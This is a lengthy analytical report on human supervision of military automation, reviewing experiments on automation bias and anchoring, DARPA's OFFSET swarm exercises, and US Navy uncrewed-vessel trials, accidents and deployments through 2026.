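Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found much more deference. Their participants saw eight grey aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, four marked with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant said from memory which it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and the participant answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile. Each participant went through this sequence 12 times.

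The robot contradicted participants in a randomly chosen half of the trials, whether they were right or wrong. In the laboratory experiment, participants' first answers were right 72 percent of the time, so the robot was wrong in about 72 percent of its disagreements, and participants would have done better by ignoring it.

| | Laboratory, 135 people | Online, 423 people |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
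| Identifications reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Decisions on whether to kill reversed when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Final identifications that were right when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Holbrook and colleagues varied whether the robot was physically present, and how human it looked and sounded. The robot told participants that it could make mistakes. Its physical presence made no detectable difference. People changed their identifications in 65 percent of disagreements with a plain machine that showed its verdict in a text box, and in 68 percent of disagreements with the animated humanoid.

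In the laboratory experiment, participants were more likely to defer when they were less sure. Those who kept their answer had rated their confidence at 66 out of 100 beforehand, and those who changed it had rated theirs at 49. Participants were also less likely to reverse an identification of civilians than one of enemies. Deferring when unsure is sensible if the adviser is good, but participants never learned which answers were right, so they could not discover that this adviser was useless.

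Holbrook's participants also could not check, because the marked image was no longer visible. In the aircraft task, participants had a guide to the wing and tail shapes and, in the easier rounds, could compare the picture with it. Operators who can zoom in on live video of a boat are more like the participants in the aircraft task, while those who see only a label and a position on a map are more like Holbrook's. A force that uses such map displays should expect its operators to defer often.

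### Anchoring among medical experts

The evidence on trained people is better in medicine, because researchers can recruit doctors to do their usual work. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. The experts did this first on their own and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI estimate.

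The AI made the experts more accurate overall. Rosbach and colleagues also found an automation bias rate of about 7 percent, counting cases where wrong advice overturned a judgment the expert had got right alone. They cite rates of 6 to 11 percent from other medical fields. More experienced experts relied less on the AI.

Advice can also pull an estimate towards itself without replacing it, an effect that psychologists call anchoring. A common measure is the weight of advice:

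Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates 40 percent, the AI's estimate is 60 percent and the pathologist settles on 50 percent, the weight given to the advice is (50 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.5. A weight of zero means the person ignored the advice, and one means they adopted it completely. Rosbach and colleagues cite an average of about 0.3 for advice in general, and 0.54 for family doctors who used AI to assess cancer risk. In their own statistical model, the AI's estimate counted for nearly as much as the expert's first estimate.

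Averaging one's own estimate with a good independent one usually improves it, so a weight near 0.5 is not a fault. It becomes a problem when the advice is badly wrong. An officer estimating how many civilians are in a building might move from ten to six because the software's estimate is two, without ever feeling that they had accepted a recommendation. A log that records only approvals and refusals would not show this influence.

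### Time pressure

Many people assume that hurried operators rely more on machines. The experiments disagree about this, and about whether it does any harm.

*Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* describes a simulated drone task in which participants looked for targets with an aid that was either very reliable or less reliable. Participants under time pressure depended on the aid more, which improved their performance when the aid was very reliable and harmed it when it was less reliable.

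An operator who agrees with everything an aid proposes will be right as often as the aid is. If the operator would be right 80 percent of the time alone, always agreeing improves accuracy when the aid is right 95 percent of the time and reduces it when the aid is right 60 percent of the time. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* summarises a 2009 experiment by Rice and Keller in which people with plenty of time often overruled a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Under time pressure, they complied with the aid and matched or outperformed it.

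Rieger and Manzey found a less favourable result in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* (2022). Their participants searched X-ray images of luggage, with 4.5 or 9 seconds for each image. Some worked alone, and others had an aid of high or low reliability. Time pressure never improved overall performance, and the person and the aid together mostly did worse than the aid alone. They failed to achieve what Gaube and colleagues call synergy, doing better together than either could separately. Rosbach and colleagues cite the luggage experiments as a case in which people relied less on automation when time was short.

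The timing of the advice may explain part of the conflict. Rieger and Manzey showed the advice before the participant's own inspection in one experiment and after it in the other, and the aid reduced the damage from time pressure only when the advice came afterwards. People with 4.5 seconds to search a suitcase may not have time to read and weigh a recommendation first, but they might use one to settle a doubt after they have looked.

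People can also rely on automation in different ways. Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues had participants match missiles to missions with a planning tool they could use whenever they wanted. Under time pressure, participants used the tool significantly more often, handing over more of the calculation, but their strategies for solving the problem did not change significantly. Whether an experiment finds more reliance can therefore depend on whether researchers measure tool use or strategy.

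In Rosbach's experiment, half of the images had a time limit. Under the limit, experts were no more likely to abandon a correct judgment after wrong advice, but they moved further towards the AI's estimate, so their errors were larger when it was wrong. In the survey by Horowitz and Kahn, people changed their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds had both shorter deadlines and pictures that hid more of the aircraft, so the survey cannot separate the effect of time pressure from that of the harder pictures.

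On this evidence, a short deadline is most dangerous when the aid is unreliable and its advice arrives before the operator has looked at anything. A commander often cannot know how reliable the aid is, because fog, new camouflage or jamming may have made it worse since its last test. These experiments also have not tested the pressure of a long battle, in which an operator has a minute for each decision but must keep making decisions for hours.

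### Remedies that researchers have tested

Skitka's second experiment compared several remedies. It used the same flight task with 144 students, 48 of whom worked alone and 96 in pairs. Some were told, as usual, that they could check the aid. Others were told that they must, and a third group was also taught what omission and commission errors are and how to avoid them. Half of the crews saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid.

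| Remedy | Experiment | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining the two kinds of error beforehand | Skitka | Students followed 2.59 of 6 wrong instructions instead of 3.84; no effect on missed events |
| Ordering people to check the aid | Skitka | No significant effect |
| A "Verify" prompt on the screen | Skitka | No significant effect |
| Adding a second crew member | Skitka | No significant effect |
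| Telling pilots that they are accountable | Mosier and colleagues | No significant effect |
| Describing the AI as still in testing instead of well tested | Horowitz and Kahn | People changed their answers about 1.7 percentage points less often |
| Giving advice after the person's own inspection | Rieger and Manzey | Reduced the damage from time pressure |

**Training** about the errors had a fairly large effect, about three-quarters of a standard deviation, but the trained students still followed 43 percent of the wrong instructions. This fits the conclusion of Parasuraman and Manzey's review that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, if "prevent" means eliminate. Training did not help students catch events that the aid missed, which is less surprising because they had no cue to start looking, whereas a wrong instruction gave them something to check.

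Skitka's pairs did no better than students working alone, which matters for any rule that requires two people to approve a strike. If two reviewers each caught half of the errors independently, together they would catch 75 percent. In Skitka's experiment, the second student also had multiplication problems to do, to simulate a co-pilot's other duties, and people often make less effort when they share a task. A second reviewer may add very little if both look at the same screen and each expects the other to check. Skitka did not test pairs in which the second person had separate information and no other work.

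Many guidelines recommend that people form their own judgment before they see the machine's. The luggage experiments support this, but the protection is limited. Holbrook's participants answered first and still reversed most of the answers the robot disagreed with. Storing first answers also lets an organisation see how often the software changes people's minds, and whether for the better. Holbrook and colleagues suggest adding a compulsory pause for thought or showing advice only on request. They cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which similar measures reduced overtrust, though the effect may not be as large in targeting.

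Being told how well the AI had been tested barely affected the general public. West Point cadets, however, changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as well tested as for one described as still in testing, whether it was human or AI. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust, although the descriptions in the experiment had no connection with whether the advice was right. Honest labels will help cadets who respond to them, but a manufacturer that exaggerates its testing could mislead cadets more easily than civilians. Neither survey tested a confidence score for each target. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which simplistic or mentally demanding explanations made misplaced trust more likely, so explanations are not a reliable substitute for such scores.

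Telling pilots that they would have to answer for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with. An order that names a responsible officer for every strike may help a later inquiry, but these results give little reason to expect that it will make the officer check more carefully.

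### From the laboratory to trained crews

None of these experiments tested serving crews on their own equipment in combat. The students and online volunteers had never used the aid before, practised for only minutes and knew there was no real danger. Experienced pathologists relied on the AI less than their junior colleagues, and cadets followed wrong advice less than civilians, so crews who know their sensors well may also do better than students. But the pathologists and Mosier's pilots still made these errors in familiar work.

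The low stakes in these experiments could distort the results in either direction. Holbrook's participants were more reluctant to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse, and real operators might be even more reluctant. But a sailor who believes that an approaching boat is about to blow up the harbour has a reason to accept an "enemy" warning, because rejecting a correct one could get friends killed. No ethical experiment can reproduce that fear, and the published results do not show whether it would make operators more or less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy".

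The artificial error rates are a more definite problem. Horowitz and Kahn randomised whether the advice they gave participants was right, and Skitka's aid failed in 12 of 100 events. A military system that failed so often would probably not stay in service. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Visual-search research by Caruso and colleagues suggests the same, so crews using a reliable system might miss a larger share of its mistakes than students do with a less reliable one.

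Skitka gave the aid to a random half of the students, so we can safely conclude that it made them miss events they would otherwise have noticed. The resulting figure of 41 percent is not a safe basis for planning the staffing of patrol boats. A navy could measure its own figure by mixing false targets into its crews' exercises, at about the rate it expects in service, and counting how many the crews approve.

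## Trials of supervised boats and drone swarms

Researchers choose when the automation fails in a laboratory study, but trials with real vehicles also bring unplanned problems, such as flat batteries, dropped radio links and boats hitting waves. The supervisor therefore has to cope with breakdowns as well as judge what the software is doing. In some published trials, one person has directed dozens of robots at once, while in others a whole team has lost control of a single boat.

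### One commander and a hundred robots

From 2017 to 2021, DARPA ran a programme called OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) to develop swarms of small aircraft and ground robots for fighting in cities. Two teams of contractors, one led by Raytheon BBN and the other by Northrop Grumman, took their swarms to mock towns where American troops train for urban combat.

Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, studied the two people who took turns commanding the Raytheon BBN swarm at the final exercise in November 2021. On the main measurement days, a single commander had 81 to 93 real vehicles, plus enough simulated ones to bring the total above 100.

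The commander stood in an upstairs room with no view of the swarm and wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a model of the town with a symbol for each vehicle. Before a mission, the team wrote a plan in phases, such as searching the buildings, finding an important target and securing it. The commander started each phase and added orders, called tactics, as reports came in.

To search a building, the commander pointed at it and chose the "Surveil" tactic. According to *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Brown and Adams, 2023), software then picked five suitable aircraft near the building, four for the walls and one for the roof. Each aircraft planned its own route, came down to take its pictures and flew back. In a statement from Oregon State University, Julie Adams compared the commander to an American football quarterback, who selects a play and makes minor adjustments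 to it. The commander was in the loop for starting a search and on the loop for the flying, and could stop a vehicle, call it back or nudge it past an obstruction.

The commander had little means of checking what the robots found. In earlier exercises, the team had found live video of little use outdoors because the images were poor and the links could not carry much data. DARPA marked civilians, enemies and bombs with printed codes that the robots' cameras could read easily. The exercise therefore tested whether one person could direct a swarm, but not whether that person would notice if the software mistook a civilian for an enemy. Adams and colleagues accept that a real recognition system would make more errors and might increase the commander's workload.

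### How hard the commanders worked

The commanders wore a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, and a microphone that recorded their speech. Every five seconds, software turned these readings into a workload score from 0 to 100, and Adams and colleagues counted 60 or more as overload. Eye trackers did not fit under the headset, so they took the visual part of the score from a model of a different job, one person supervising one aircraft.

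Of 12,181 scores, 377 (3.1 percent) reached overload. The share varied greatly between shifts:

| Shift, November 2021 | Commander | Vehicles | Scores in overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11th, mid-afternoon | A | 26 simulated | 9.5% |
| 14th | A | About 90 real, plus simulated ones | 0.5% |
| 16th, while visitors watched | B | 91 real | 16.2% |
| 16th, after the visitors left | B | 91 real, 30 simulated | 4.7% |
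| 17th, midday, with the network failing | B | Up to 81 real or 125 simulated | 6.1% |

The number of vehicles explains little of this variation. Commander A spent far more time in overload with 26 simulated vehicles than with about 90 real ones. The comparison is imperfect because the team had no speech recordings for the 11th and used an average from a model instead. Commander B was busiest when distinguished visitors were watching and the team wanted every vehicle moving at once. Commanders normally waited for blocked vehicles to free themselves, but that morning commander B issued extra orders to clear them.

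The longest unbroken overload lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds, on the 17th, when almost no real vehicles were moving. The mobile network that connected the swarm had been failing, and commander B was trying to get orders through. Later in the same shift, the commander launched the mission plan in strong gusts, and drones of an older model began falling from the sky almost immediately. The display was not updating, and the commander could not issue orders. About six minutes after the launch, with the connection repaired, the commander began recalling the remaining drones of that model. The recall order had been on the menu throughout, but for much of that time the commander could not send it, which made it what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option.

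Commander A described another period in which position data arrived at least half a minute late, but the team kept sending vehicles out. "We were flying blind," the commander said. A drone moving at 5 metres per second travels 150 metres in 30 seconds. No enemy was jamming the network in either case.

Some of the overload on the visitors' day may have been nerves, since stress raises heart and breathing rates, and commander B gave the highest possible stress rating shortly before the shift. A low workload score does not prove good supervision, because Adams and colleagues measured how hard the commanders worked and did not count the problems they missed. Both commanders had helped develop the system and used it for several hours a week, so a newly trained soldier would probably find the job harder.

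### The people behind the commander

The "one commander" worked with a larger team, whose other members laid out the vehicles, ran the software that relayed orders, watched for danger in the field and swapped batteries by hand. A team leader sometimes told the commander what to do next.

Brown and Adams report that each aircraft flew for only 10 to 20 minutes on a battery. Keeping 81 aircraft in the air for an hour would therefore take between 243 and 486 batteries. The team planned to bring at least 250 vehicles but ended up with 183. Satellite positioning could be wrong by 5 metres, so the crew parked the vehicles 5 metres apart. Even then, aircraft blocked one another over the launch area and used up their batteries hovering while they looked for a clear path.

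The Northrop Grumman team had one user control 174 vehicles, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) describes the five human roles involved. A swarm commander decided on the plan but gave the swarm no direct orders. An operator turned the plan into orders, and a health engineer monitored the network and dealt with faulty robots. A field operations officer and a support crew handled launches, repairs and safety. The team settled on these roles over five exercises, based on how much responsibility one person could handle.

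If each of the first three roles had one person, there were 58 vehicles per supervisor and fewer per member of staff. Taranta and colleagues expect the field crew to shrink as the technology matures. That seems likely for the people who change batteries, since aircraft that fly longer on a charge would need fewer changes, but less likely for the health engineer, because a larger swarm has more robots that can fail.

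On the last day, the two Raytheon BBN commanders shared the work by dividing their part of the town into east and west. They put 140 real vehicles in the launch area. Commander A never reached overload and felt that the workload had fallen. Commander B, for whom the team collected no readings during that shift, felt that it had risen, because the two had to talk more and work out which of them had caused something near the boundary. A second supervisor can help, but this arrangement also gave each commander another person to keep track of. Because each had separate territory, it did not provide a second check on the same decision.

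Both commanders said that picking out individual vehicles for an order added to their workload. At one stage the software assigned real and simulated vehicles to the same order without distinguishing between them, so Commander A had to pick out the simulated aircraft one by one, knowing that a mistake could launch a real one near the safety crew. Commanders could manage a swarm of this size because they could give orders to a whole group, and they lost that advantage whenever they could not trust the automatic assignment.

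### Long voyages

A ship in the open ocean needs much less attention than a swarm in a town. In the Overlord programme, the Pentagon and the Navy fitted commercial vessels with software to sail by themselves. The Pentagon reported in 2021 that one of them, *Nomad*, had travelled 4,421 nautical miles from the Gulf Coast to California, 98 percent of it in autonomous mode. The remaining 2 percent, about 88 nautical miles, included the Panama Canal, where people steered the ship. Because the hardest parts of a voyage are often short, a percentage of distance gives them little weight.

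It is also unclear what percentage would have counted as a success. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the Navy's large uncrewed vessels in *Uncrewed Maritime Systems* (2022) and found that the Navy had not yet set criteria for evaluating its prototypes.

Leidos, the maker of the uncrewed ship *Sea Hunter*, says it "operated autonomously" for more than 2,000 nautical miles from Pearl Harbor to San Diego in 2026 (ON&T, *Sea Hunter and Seahawk Hit Milestones at RIMPAC*; Defense Daily, *Leidos MUSVs Successfully Operated With Navy At RIMPAC, Carrier Strike Group*, 2026). Leidos also says the sister ship *Seahawk*, which has since joined a carrier group, can be controlled remotely over backup communications, so people can intervene on at least that ship. The ON&T account does not mention who was watching *Sea Hunter* or how often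 they stepped in, so "operated autonomously" could describe a voyage with many course corrections or none.

Even a perfect voyage of that length would leave a lot of uncertainty. Suppose that serious failures happen at random, at a steady average rate per mile. The chance of completing a voyage without one is then:

Chance of no failure = e^(−distance × failures per mile)

A ship that fails once every 667 miles on average has a 5 percent chance of sailing 2,000 miles without a failure, since e^(−3) is about 0.05. A 2,000-mile trial without a failure therefore rules out only failure rates worse than about one in 667 miles, with 95 percent confidence. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 miles would take 30,000 miles without a failure. The trial conditions would also have to resemble those in service, because a record from the open Pacific is weak evidence of how the ship will perform in a harbour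 full of fishing boats.

### The towed boat

Two accidents off California in the summer of 2025 happened in more crowded conditions. In one of them, on 23 June, a support boat was towing an uncrewed boat out of Channel Islands Harbor. According to a Navy statement in DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, the uncrewed boat "received an inadvertent command that turned the engine on". It accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, putting the captain in the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention. Reuters later reported that BlackSea Technologies had built the uncrewed boat.

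The accident would have been easiest to prevent before the tow began, by locking the engine so that no command could start it. Nothing in the Navy's statement suggests that anyone did this. Once the boats were moving, whoever or whatever sent the command had control. The Navy did not answer when DefenseScoop asked whether a person or a technical fault was responsible. *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (The Maritime Executive, 2025) states that a person sent the command, but the Navy has not confirmed this.

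After the engine started, the captain could see the danger but probably had no way to shut down the other boat. If the towline was 20 metres long and the boat accelerated at 2 metres per second squared, an operator with a stop button would have had about four and a half seconds to act before it drew level.

The boat carried out an order that nobody intended to give it, so greater autonomy was not an obvious cause of this accident. Requiring a person to order the engine start and then confirm it in a second step might have protected the captain better than having someone watch the boat.

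### The collision

About a month later, the Navy ran a test meant to showcase its leading uncrewed boats. Reuters obtained videos and spoke to a dozen people familiar with the programme. A boat built by Saronic, a rival of BlackSea, stalled. While officials worked on a software fault, a BlackSea boat hit the stalled boat's starboard side, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. The Maritime Executive adds that the BlackSea boat was travelling fast, rode up on a wave just before the impact and appeared to continue on its course afterwards.

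The officials working on the stalled boat were supervising it closely but could not move it out of the way. By then, only the person or software controlling the BlackSea boat could have prevented the collision. That boat, a Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC), can run by itself or under remote control, and the published accounts do not establish which it was doing. If a person was steering, they either did not see the stalled boat or reacted too late. If software was steering, it failed to avoid an obstacle, and any human supervising it failed to stop it.

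At 30 knots, a boat covers about 15 metres per second, so a supervisor who needed ten seconds to recognise a hazard and send a stop order would have had to start while the boat was more than 150 metres from it, with extra room for the boat to slow down. Once the wave had lifted the boat out of the water, a stop order could no longer help.

The organisers could have ordered every boat to stop as soon as one stalled, before turning to the software fault. This would have been simpler and would not have depended on fast reactions. The Navy and both manufacturers declined to comment, so it is not clear whether the test had such a rule. The OFFSET commanders were also busiest when diagnosing faults, and a supervisor who is repairing one machine has less attention for the others.

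A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that a combination of software failures and human error caused both accidents, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers. This is plausible because the Navy buys boats and software from different companies, and a stop order has to pass through both systems, but it is the account of one unnamed person. After the collision, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied software for some of the vessels. The Pentagon did not respond to questions about the cause, and L3Harris says it stands behind the safety of its product.

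These two accidents are not enough to calculate a failure rate, because the total hours of testing are not public. BlackSea was building dozens of these boats a month at the time. In the spring of 2026, Reuters reported that another GARC had become inoperable during a failed test in the Middle East, where boats of the same model were on patrol. That report also relies on one source, and the Pentagon declined to comment on the test. Either a dead engine or a lost command link would leave a boat inoperable, so the incident is not evidence of whether the boat's supervisors did their job.

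### Control from another country and from a cockpit

The supervisor of an uncrewed boat can be far away. In a trial from 16 to 24 April 2025, staff of the US 6th Fleet in Naples, Italy, controlled uncrewed systems off Troia in Portugal, roughly 2,000 kilometres away. Holloway (2025) describes the trial in *Naval Engineers Control Unmanned Vessels Across Countries from Mission Operation Center*, written for the Navy engineering centre that developed the control system. The system, Vesuvius Spiral 2, is designed to let one operator manage aircraft, boats and underwater vehicles together.

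The trial is reasonable evidence that orders and sensor data can travel between a headquarters and boats in another country. It is much weaker evidence about supervision, because Holloway uses the word "control" without specifying whether the staff in Naples steered the boats or gave them destinations, and reports neither the number of vehicles per operator nor the delay on the link. An engineer on the project says one operator commanding several kinds of vehicle expands the Navy's reach without more personnel. The OFFSET teams' experience gives reason to doubt this, unless the Navy can do without people to launch, repair and monitor the vehicles.

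The engineers in Portugal also tested automatic target recognition. One of the centre's researchers says the burden on operators falls dramatically when machines can "reliably distinguish friend from foe". The article gives no accuracy figures, so it is unclear how reliably the system did this. Even a system that was almost always right could lead operators to miss targets it did not flag, as Skitka's aid led its users to miss events.

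The US Air Force is testing supervision of drones by fighter pilots, who already have the demanding job of flying their own aircraft. Its collaborative combat aircraft are uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside fighters. The fighter pilot gives them tasks, such as flying to a location, and software plans the route and flies the aircraft. In October 2025, an F-22 pilot used a tablet in the cockpit to command an MQ-20, an older jet drone standing in for the new aircraft, over a range in Nevada.

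Later that month Anduril's YFQ-44A, one of two prototypes, made its first flight. Anduril said nobody flew it with a stick and throttle. The software followed a prepared plan and managed the engine. An operator was on the loop for flying, watching the aircraft and able to send it home by pressing a button.

These tests help show whether a pilot can pass a task to another aircraft and whether that aircraft can carry it out. They do not establish how well a pilot in a dogfight would notice an uncrewed aircraft doing the wrong thing. Laboratory findings on complacency give reason to doubt that pilots would notice reliably, because flying a fighter in combat leaves little attention for monitoring another aircraft.

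### Why trials seldom became programmes

The Navy has experimented with uncrewed vessels for decades, but few of these efforts have become acquisition programmes, which have their own budgets and schedules for buying equipment. GAO's *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026), which draws on interviews with more than 200 officials, attributes this to the Navy's organisation. Senior leaders changed too often to complete reforms that the Navy had known it needed for over a decade. Separate offices for ships, submarines and aircraft made uncrewed systems compete for money with large traditional projects. This left little for sensors and software that several kinds of vehicle could have shared.

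The Navy also fixed detailed requirements at the start of its largest uncrewed projects, which made it hard to change designs based on test results. GAO recommends building and testing in short cycles and revising the requirements based on user feedback.

None of these reasons concerns the quality of human supervision. A trial may have had excellent operators and still led to nothing further, and a boat can go into production before anyone has shown that people can supervise it safely. According to the U.S. Navy, the GARC's production contract dates from July 2024, about a year before the accidents off California.

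The auditors finished their work in March 2025 and published an unclassified version in June 2026. Between those dates, the Navy put one executive in charge of buying these systems, which may address some of the criticism about divided responsibility. But it does not guarantee that engineers will hear what operators learned in a trial early enough to change the design. OFFSET's developers did make such changes on a small scale, adding tools during the final exercise that made orders easier to give. Commander A found the later shifts less stressful, partly because of these tools and partly because the visitors had left.

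## American drones and ships in service and in combat

During 2026, the US Navy sent a crewless ship to sea with an aircraft carrier, and American forces used uncrewed boats and drones in the war with Iran, which began on 28 February. Commanders had to use these machines where the war required them, while the organiser of a trial can choose conditions in which they are expected to perform well. But commanders disclose much less than researchers do about a trial. The Navy and Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters for American operations in the Middle East, have usually named the vehicle and often the unit that ran it. They have seldom explained what the software was doing and what a person was doing.

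### *Seahawk* and the people who run it

*Seahawk* is a three-hulled ship nearly 135 feet (41 metres) long, designed to run for months without a crew or routine maintenance. It joined the strike group of the carrier *Theodore Roosevelt*, which left San Diego for the Middle East in late September 2026, according to Naval Today's *US Navy deploys USV with Carrier Strike Group for first time* (2026). On 8 September, weeks before the group left port, *Seahawk*'s maker, Leidos, called it the first medium uncrewed surface vessel (USV) to deploy operationally with a carrier group.

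Leidos has published a list of what the software can do, which ON&T reproduces. The list implies some human tasks, such as setting the "commanded waypoints" that the software follows.

| Function | Software | People |
|---|---|---|
| Route | Steers between waypoints (points on the chart), even without GPS | Choose the waypoints |
| Restricted areas | Steers around them | Mark them out beforehand |
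| Collision avoidance | Detects hazards and follows the international rules for ships | Can take over by remote control |
| Communications | Switches to a backup link if the main one fails | Send orders over whichever link works |
| Surveillance | Collects data; how much it analyses is unknown | Use the data aboard crewed ships |

Neither Leidos nor the Navy has published how often sailors took over from the software, or why.

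In April, five months before the carrier left, a Navy photograph showed a sailor operating *Seahawk* remotely. Plummer (2026), in *Theodore Roosevelt Carrier Strike Group Trains with Unmanned Surface Vessel*, identifies the sailor as Jesse Osborne and the equipment as a "local teleoperated control system". The photograph is good evidence that sailors can teleoperate the ship and practise doing so, but it captures one moment of a training exercise and is weak evidence of how they run the ship the rest of the time. Crews have good reason to practise even a backup they seldom need because, as Bainbridge argued, manual skill fades without use. The word "local" suggests that the controller was close to the ship, but the Navy did not disclose whether Osborne was on an escort, on a support boat or aboard *Seahawk*.

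Osborne belongs to Unmanned Surface Vessel Division 13, one of several small units that run these craft. The journalist Fletcher reported in January 2026 that the Navy was about to form three such divisions, had created a career path for their officers, and had expanded its fleet of small USVs from four to hundreds during 2025. Fletcher called the vessels fully autonomous, but Plummer photographed Osborne at the controls three months later.

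In another of Plummer's photographs, staff of a destroyer squadron aboard the *Theodore Roosevelt* take part in the same training with Division 13. This suggests that officers on the carrier decide what *Seahawk* should do and the division's sailors carry out those decisions. The Navy has not confirmed that it splits the work this way on the deployment, or where the division's sailors are located.

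Osborne is a robotics warfare specialist, an enlisted job that the Navy created in 2024. Christian Butler, one of the first specialists, explained the work in *Where Robots Dare* (Sanders, 2025). He had been an electronics technician, repairing equipment for others to use, but a robotics warfare specialist has to both repair and operate a vehicle. In November 2024, Sanders photographed specialists setting up their own control station for GARC boats at a base in San Diego.

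Effective oversight requires knowing when to distrust a boat's sensors, and an operator who has repaired them may know this better than anyone. But an operator who also does repairs could leave the boat unwatched while working on a fault. One team in DARPA's swarm exercises gave faulty robots to a separate engineer.

The Navy did not tell reporters what it wanted to learn from the deployment. In Breaking Defense's *A Navy carrier is about to deploy with a robot ship*, Bryan Clark, a retired submarine officer, expected *Seahawk* to gather intelligence and perhaps carry out electronic warfare. Bradley Martin, a retired Navy captain at the research organisation RAND, expected the Navy to test how reliably it could communicate with *Seahawk* and to explore whether to keep the ship near the carrier or send it over the horizon.

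That choice of position would change the supervision considerably. Near the carrier, sailors on other ships can see the traffic around *Seahawk* and warn its operators about a mistake. When *Seahawk* is beyond the horizon, its operators probably depend on a satellite or relay aircraft to communicate with it, and on its own sensors to see the surrounding sea. If those sensors miss a fishing boat, the operators will probably miss it too.

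### Plans for ships that carry missiles

The Navy has not announced any weapons on *Seahawk*, and Martin doubts that it is ready to fire any from the ship, but it plans to arm later vessels. The most detailed description of how it might control those weapons is in a July 2025 request to industry, reprinted in the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Large Unmanned Surface Vessels (USVs)* (2026). The request was for the Modular Attack Surface Craft, a family of ships that would carry weapons or sensors in shipping containers. One of these containers would almost certainly be a four-cell launcher for missiles such as the Tomahawk, according to a press report that the research service quotes.

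The Navy wanted operators to control the ship from a station ashore or on another vessel. The ship itself had to avoid collisions, including in poor visibility, and "safely continue the mission if communications with the control station are lost". A control station that could run several ships at once was a lower priority but still "strongly desired".

The Navy also wanted the ship to avoid collisions when it was not allowed to transmit. Warships often keep radio silence to avoid detection, so the Navy itself would be cutting part of the command link. A silent ship can still receive orders, but it cannot send back video or report what it has detected. Its operators could still intervene, but they would not know enough to do it well, and might order the ship to turn when a ferry was in the way.

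The request described how the ship should steer but not who would approve a missile launch. The Navy intended such ships to serve as extra magazines for crewed warships, which implies that officers on those warships would choose the targets. The ships would then be semi-autonomous weapon systems under the Pentagon's directive. But the request did not specify whether "continue the mission" meant keeping to a patrol route or carrying out a planned launch.

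In March 2026, the Navy replaced this programme with a competition for medium USVs that companies have already largely developed. Rebecca Gassler, who runs the Navy's purchases of robotic systems, and Rear Admiral Derek Trinque explained the change to a Senate subcommittee in April. They wrote in their testimony, *Maritime Unmanned Surface Vessels* (2026), that crewed ships would "assure command and control" of uncrewed systems in the hardest combat conditions. Uncrewed vessels would scout, screen and harass the enemy, and could take more risk than crewed ships.

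A crewed ship nearby can supervise uncrewed vessels over short-range radio links, which are harder to jam than a satellite connection. But the supervisors are then within reach of the enemy and have their own ship to defend. In an attack on the group, they would be busiest just when the uncrewed vessels needed the most attention. A fighter pilot commanding a drone during a dogfight has the same difficulty.

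Gassler and Trinque also told the senators that the Navy was considering ships that contractors would operate, and in some cases own. They did not discuss whether contractors could operate an armed ship. If they could, the person at the console might work for a company that wants to show its software works without help. Sterz and colleagues would treat that motive as a problem of fitting intentions.

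Congress has paid more attention to the engines of USVs than to the people who supervise them. A law of December 2025 bars the Navy from accepting a medium or large USV until its engines and electrical systems have run for 720 hours (30 days) without repair, which is long enough to cross an ocean. The law sets no similar test for the people at the control station, such as whether they notice a planted fault on the 29th day. A draft defence bill of May 2026 would partly address this by requiring the Navy to confirm that it has worked out how to use a USV before accepting one.

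### GARC patrols at walking pace

The first American USVs known to have served in the war with Iran were GARCs, the five-metre speedboats made by BlackSea that were involved in accidents off California in 2025. In late March 2026, Central Command's spokesman, Tim Hawkins, told Reuters that they had spent more than 450 hours under way and covered more than 2,200 nautical miles on patrol. There was no sign that the United States had used them to attack.

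The two figures give an average speed of about 4.9 knots, roughly the pace of a slow jog. The boats may have cruised at that speed throughout, or they may have hurried to a position and then drifted. At 25 knots, they would have covered the 2,200 miles in 88 hours and spent the remaining 360 or so hours nearly still. Both patterns suit a boat that watches a stretch of water, and Hawkins said the GARC's purpose was to improve awareness of activity in the region's waters.

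Low speed gives a supervisor more time to avoid hazards, but it does not help against a fast attacker. A boat at 5 knots covers about 26 metres in ten seconds, compared with more than 150 metres at 30 knots, so an operator who notices a hazard late can often still stop a slow boat in time.

Slow patrols also involve long watches with little to do, like the four-hour sessions in which Cummings and colleagues' volunteers were often distracted. With one operator per boat, 450 hours would take more than 110 four-hour watches.

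When Reuters published the figures, the fighting had lasted nearly four weeks, or about 650 hours. If the boats' hours were counted from the start of the war, an average of less than one GARC was at sea at any time. The boats may have gone out in groups with long gaps between patrols, but the figures are not evidence that one person can supervise a large fleet for weeks.

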